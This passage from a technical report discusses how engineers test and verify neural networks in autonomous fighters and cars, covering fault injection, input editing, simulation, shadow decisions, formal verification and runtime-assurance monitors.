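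The layer also has many axes with no assigned concept, and later layers can use all of them, so it is not a bottleneck. An engineer who turns up the F-16 axis while the camera shows an F-35 may leave plenty of evidence for the F-35 on the other axes. Concept whitening makes the concept easier to find, but the engineer still has to measure whether inserting it works.

### Injecting errors where perception ends

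Self-driving researchers already use injection at joints heavily, mostly to see how a car behaves when its perception is wrong. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five other vehicles with right of way approached. The controller received a table of the vehicles' positions, predicted when the junction would be clear, and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in a gap. They ran the scenario 18,356 times and falsified the controller's information in 9,661 of the runs.

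| Injected error | What the controller receives | Effect on the odds of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A real vehicle is left out | Higher |
| Phantom | A vehicle that isn't there | Higher |
| Blind region | Nothing from one strip of the view | Higher |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | Higher |
| Delay | Positions from 20 or 40 cycles earlier | Higher |
| Linear drift | All positions shifted | No significant change |

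Linear drift still brought the car significantly closer to the other vehicles, so a test that counted only collisions would have missed its effect.

The phantom vehicle test closely resembles the F-16 test, because the controller acts on an object that doesn't exist in the simulated world. Nascimento and colleagues didn't have to find a concept direction or choose a strength for it, but they also had no trained perception network in the loop. Their perception module took the true positions and speeds from the simulator and removed whatever lay outside the camera's view. They deliberately chose a simple, predictable controller so they could attribute the results to the injected errors. The experiment shows how to test a separate decision module, but it doesn't help with a network that maps pixels directly to steering.

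This method is also better than the clean F-16 test at showing whether the decision logic depends on perfect perception. The engineer can inject an F-16 that flickers in and out, arrives late or sits five degrees from its true position. Nascimento and colleagues used error probabilities from 1% to 50%. But real errors tend to cluster. A perception network that loses an aircraft in cloud will probably lose it for several seconds, and may lose the aircraft's wingman at the same time. If the engineer's error model leaves out this clustering, the controller may pass the test and still fail in cloud.

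An injection that changes nothing is hard to interpret here as well, because later software can mask an error before it reaches the brakes, for example by averaging positions over time. The engineer should record what each later module does, not just the vehicle's final movement.

### Changing what the sensors receive

If the network is not divided into separate modules, the engineer can change its input instead, by rendering an F-16 in a simulator or editing one into a recorded image. This works on any network, and it produces only activations that some input can cause.

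The drawback is that an attack on the rendered F-16 could still come from a fault in either perception or reasoning. It could also come from the rendering itself, if the network would have recognised a real F-16 but not this picture of one.

An editing tool can easily introduce noise and changes in lighting, which may alter a network's action. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, describe neural networks for driving assistance as highly sensitive to both. A simple control is to use the same tool to replace the F-35 in an image with another F-35. If the network's action changes, the editing is responsible.

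Test inputs are harder to edit consistently when a system uses several sensors. Production systems such as Waymo's and Baidu's Apollo typically combine sensors to perceive their surroundings, according to *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025). A fighter might similarly compare its camera with its radar. Painting an F-16 into the camera image alone would then test how the system handles a disagreement between sensors, rather than how it responds to an F-16.

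A full simulation can keep the sensors consistent, but testers have to show that it is realistic enough. Porter and colleagues point out that this is circular for a black box, because validating the simulation requires knowing which features of the world matter to the system, and testers want the simulation because they don't know. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems similarly warns that a learned model may respond to features that people would consider irrelevant and therefore leave out of the simulation. It adds that tests may miss important failures unless they run the actual software on the intended processors.

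Recorded data is realistic but can't respond to the system. Porter and colleagues describe a drone that would move to get a better view of an ambiguous object. A recording can't provide that new view, so testers don't learn what the drone would have done next.

Reading the network can remove some of the ambiguity without injection. Suppose the engineer renders an F-16 and a well-tested probe detects "F-16" in a middle layer, but the network attacks anyway. A reasoning fault is then much more likely than before. If the probe detects an F-35 instead, the engineer should check perception first. As the earlier sections showed, the probe may be reading information that the decision doesn't use, so its result suggests where the fault is but doesn't prove it. Reading still takes much less work than a reliable injection, and it uses methods that already work well.

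Engineers can also test decisions by waiting for real F-16s to appear. Porter and colleagues suggest approving a multi-role fighter for reconnaissance only, then having it record in real missions what it would have done with its other capabilities. Evaluators study these "shadow" decisions before allowing it to do more. The input is real, and a wrong decision harms no one because the fighter doesn't act on it. For the same reason, evaluators never see what it would have decided next. They also see only the situations that happen to occur. The fighter will eventually encounter an allied F-16, but it may not encounter a J-30 until there is a war.

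### Proving what follows from a set of states

An injection tests one internal state at a time. Formal verification uses mathematics to check a whole set of states, including ones that tests might miss. Specifying which set means "F-16" is difficult because nobody can define it as a condition on pixels.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, define the set of inputs by which units are on. In a network with ReLUs, a unit is on if its value before the ReLU is positive. For each class of image, they list the units that are on in at least a fraction *δ* of the training images and the units that are off in at least the same fraction. These lists form a pattern, which an image follows if every listed unit is in its listed state. They then use a verification program to try to prove that no input following the pattern can receive the wrong label.

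They tested this on handwritten digits, with small networks of 256 units per layer. The figures below are for the digit 1.

| *δ* | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 of 1,135 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 of 1,135 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 of 1,135 | 0 |

Lowering *δ* adds more units to the list, so fewer images satisfy the whole list. At a *δ* of 0.99, the program proved that every possible input that follows the pattern gets the label 1, and the pattern covered 84% of the test images of that digit. At the same *δ*, the patterns for the other digits covered between 71% and 82% of their test images.

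This result is much stronger than any number of successful injections, but it is limited to digits. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, no useful pattern existed at *δ* = 1. The researchers had to limit the proofs to the neighbourhood of particular images, and at the largest neighbourhood they verified at most three of seven. Geng and colleagues also defined patterns for output classes. For a fighter whose outputs are actions, the engineer would need a pattern for an intermediate concept, which their experiments don't include.

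Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, came closer to that. They examined a network from Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next point for a car to drive to. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left". Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small classifier on a layer near the output to detect "the road bends right".
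2. Record the range of values that each unit in that layer takes over the training images.
3. Search mathematically for any state within those ranges that the classifier accepts and that leads to the forbidden output. If there is none, the statement holds for all of them.
4. While the car drives, raise a warning whenever the layer leaves the recorded ranges, because the proof no longer applies.

For the F-16, the classifier would detect the aircraft and the forbidden output would be "attack". The engineer would in effect inject every F-16 state in the region at once, without choosing a vector or a strength.

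The choice of region matters because a proof can fail on states that never occur. Suppose two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, and the network attacks if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.5. The network can never attack, but a region defined by each unit's separate range includes the state (1, 0), where it would, so the proof fails. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem and sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring units. In the example, that difference is always 0, so recording it excludes (1, 0) and the proof succeeds.

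The researchers could prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, provided the layer's values stay within their recorded range. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and they suspect this is because of a flaw in the network itself. For some concepts, they did not reach the proof stage. A classifier for vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance near the output, probably because the network had already discarded information it didn't need. Information about an aircraft's type might likewise be lost by the layer where verification becomes feasible.

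The proof also depends on the classifier. Cheng and colleagues let *γ* be the probability that an input has the property and the classifier misses it, and offer a guarantee with probability 1 − *γ*. That probability can make the proof sound stronger than it is. If 1% of images contain an F-16 and the classifier misses a tenth of those, *γ* is 0.001 and the guarantee is 99.9%, but the proof doesn't cover one in ten of the images that contain an F-16.

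Network size also limits formal verification. The Department of Defense mentions a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is enough for some safety-critical uses but far smaller than a large language model. It also notes that most formal methods assume exact arithmetic, while networks run on rounded numbers. Verifying only the last few layers, as Cheng and colleagues did, reduces the size problem, but the engineer then relies on the concept still being present in those layers.

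### What the 2025 guidebooks ask for

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for the fault-tracing instruments mentioned in the first section. Engineers build recording tools into the system, capture data from its sensors and algorithms, and display its internal state. Under this heading, the guidebook calls for measurement but not injection. Its description does include "experimentation and manipulation", but this means changing the scenario and the environment and then watching how the system responds.

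The department covers injection separately, in its recommendation for the test user interface described at the start of this report. That recommendation suits a system with modules, but it doesn't specify what testers should write into a trained network, or where. The department also warns that injected test conditions may not capture the complexity of the real world.

In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense recommends considering whether to keep diagnostic instruments in a system after it enters service, even though they add weight, use power and need cooling. One reason is that every retraining changes a model's performance unpredictably. The same reasoning applies to concept directions.

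Porter and colleagues proposed that the recording equipment also inject values, as the first section described. Neither guidebook goes that far, and for trained networks this caution seems right. The department says in the autonomous-systems guidebook that resources for cognitive instrumentation are currently lacking, and a programme that can't yet record a network's reasoning isn't ready to overwrite it.

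### Is a more testable system worth a less capable one?

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task and reduced it by a few percentage points on the bird task, but neither task is much like air combat. The loss is likely to be small where people already know which concepts matter, and larger where the network's advantage comes from cues that nobody has named. An aircraft's type, allegiance, position and behaviour probably cover most of what matters in deciding whether to shoot at it, but they probably do not cover most of what matters for the flying itself.

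Testability can also make up for some of the lost performance. To show with 95% confidence that a decision fails less than once in 1,000 cases, an engineer needs about 3,000 varied trials without a failure. With a joint before the decision module, engineers can run these on a computer in minutes, fix any problems they find, and run them all again. With a single block, every trial needs a realistic input, and engineers have to investigate each failure separately. A modular system that starts out slightly worse could easily end up safer, though nobody has made that comparison for a fighter.

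Designers can use a readable design for one part of a system and a neural network for another. The Audi network ran as a standby for a readable, conventional system that identifies objects and lane markings first. The Department of Defense describes a related arrangement called runtime assurance, in which a predictable program monitors the autonomous system and can override it if it is about to do something unsafe. An engineer could put a rule such as "never fire at a friendly aircraft" in that program and test it by typing in "F-16".

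This doesn't affect the network's performance unless the program intervenes. But it adds complexity and requires more computation, and the department considers defining the boundary of safe behaviour a significant challenge. The program also needs its own way to recognise an F-16. If it relies on the same camera, or on the network's own classification, haze that causes the network to misidentify the aircraft may well cause the program to misidentify it too.
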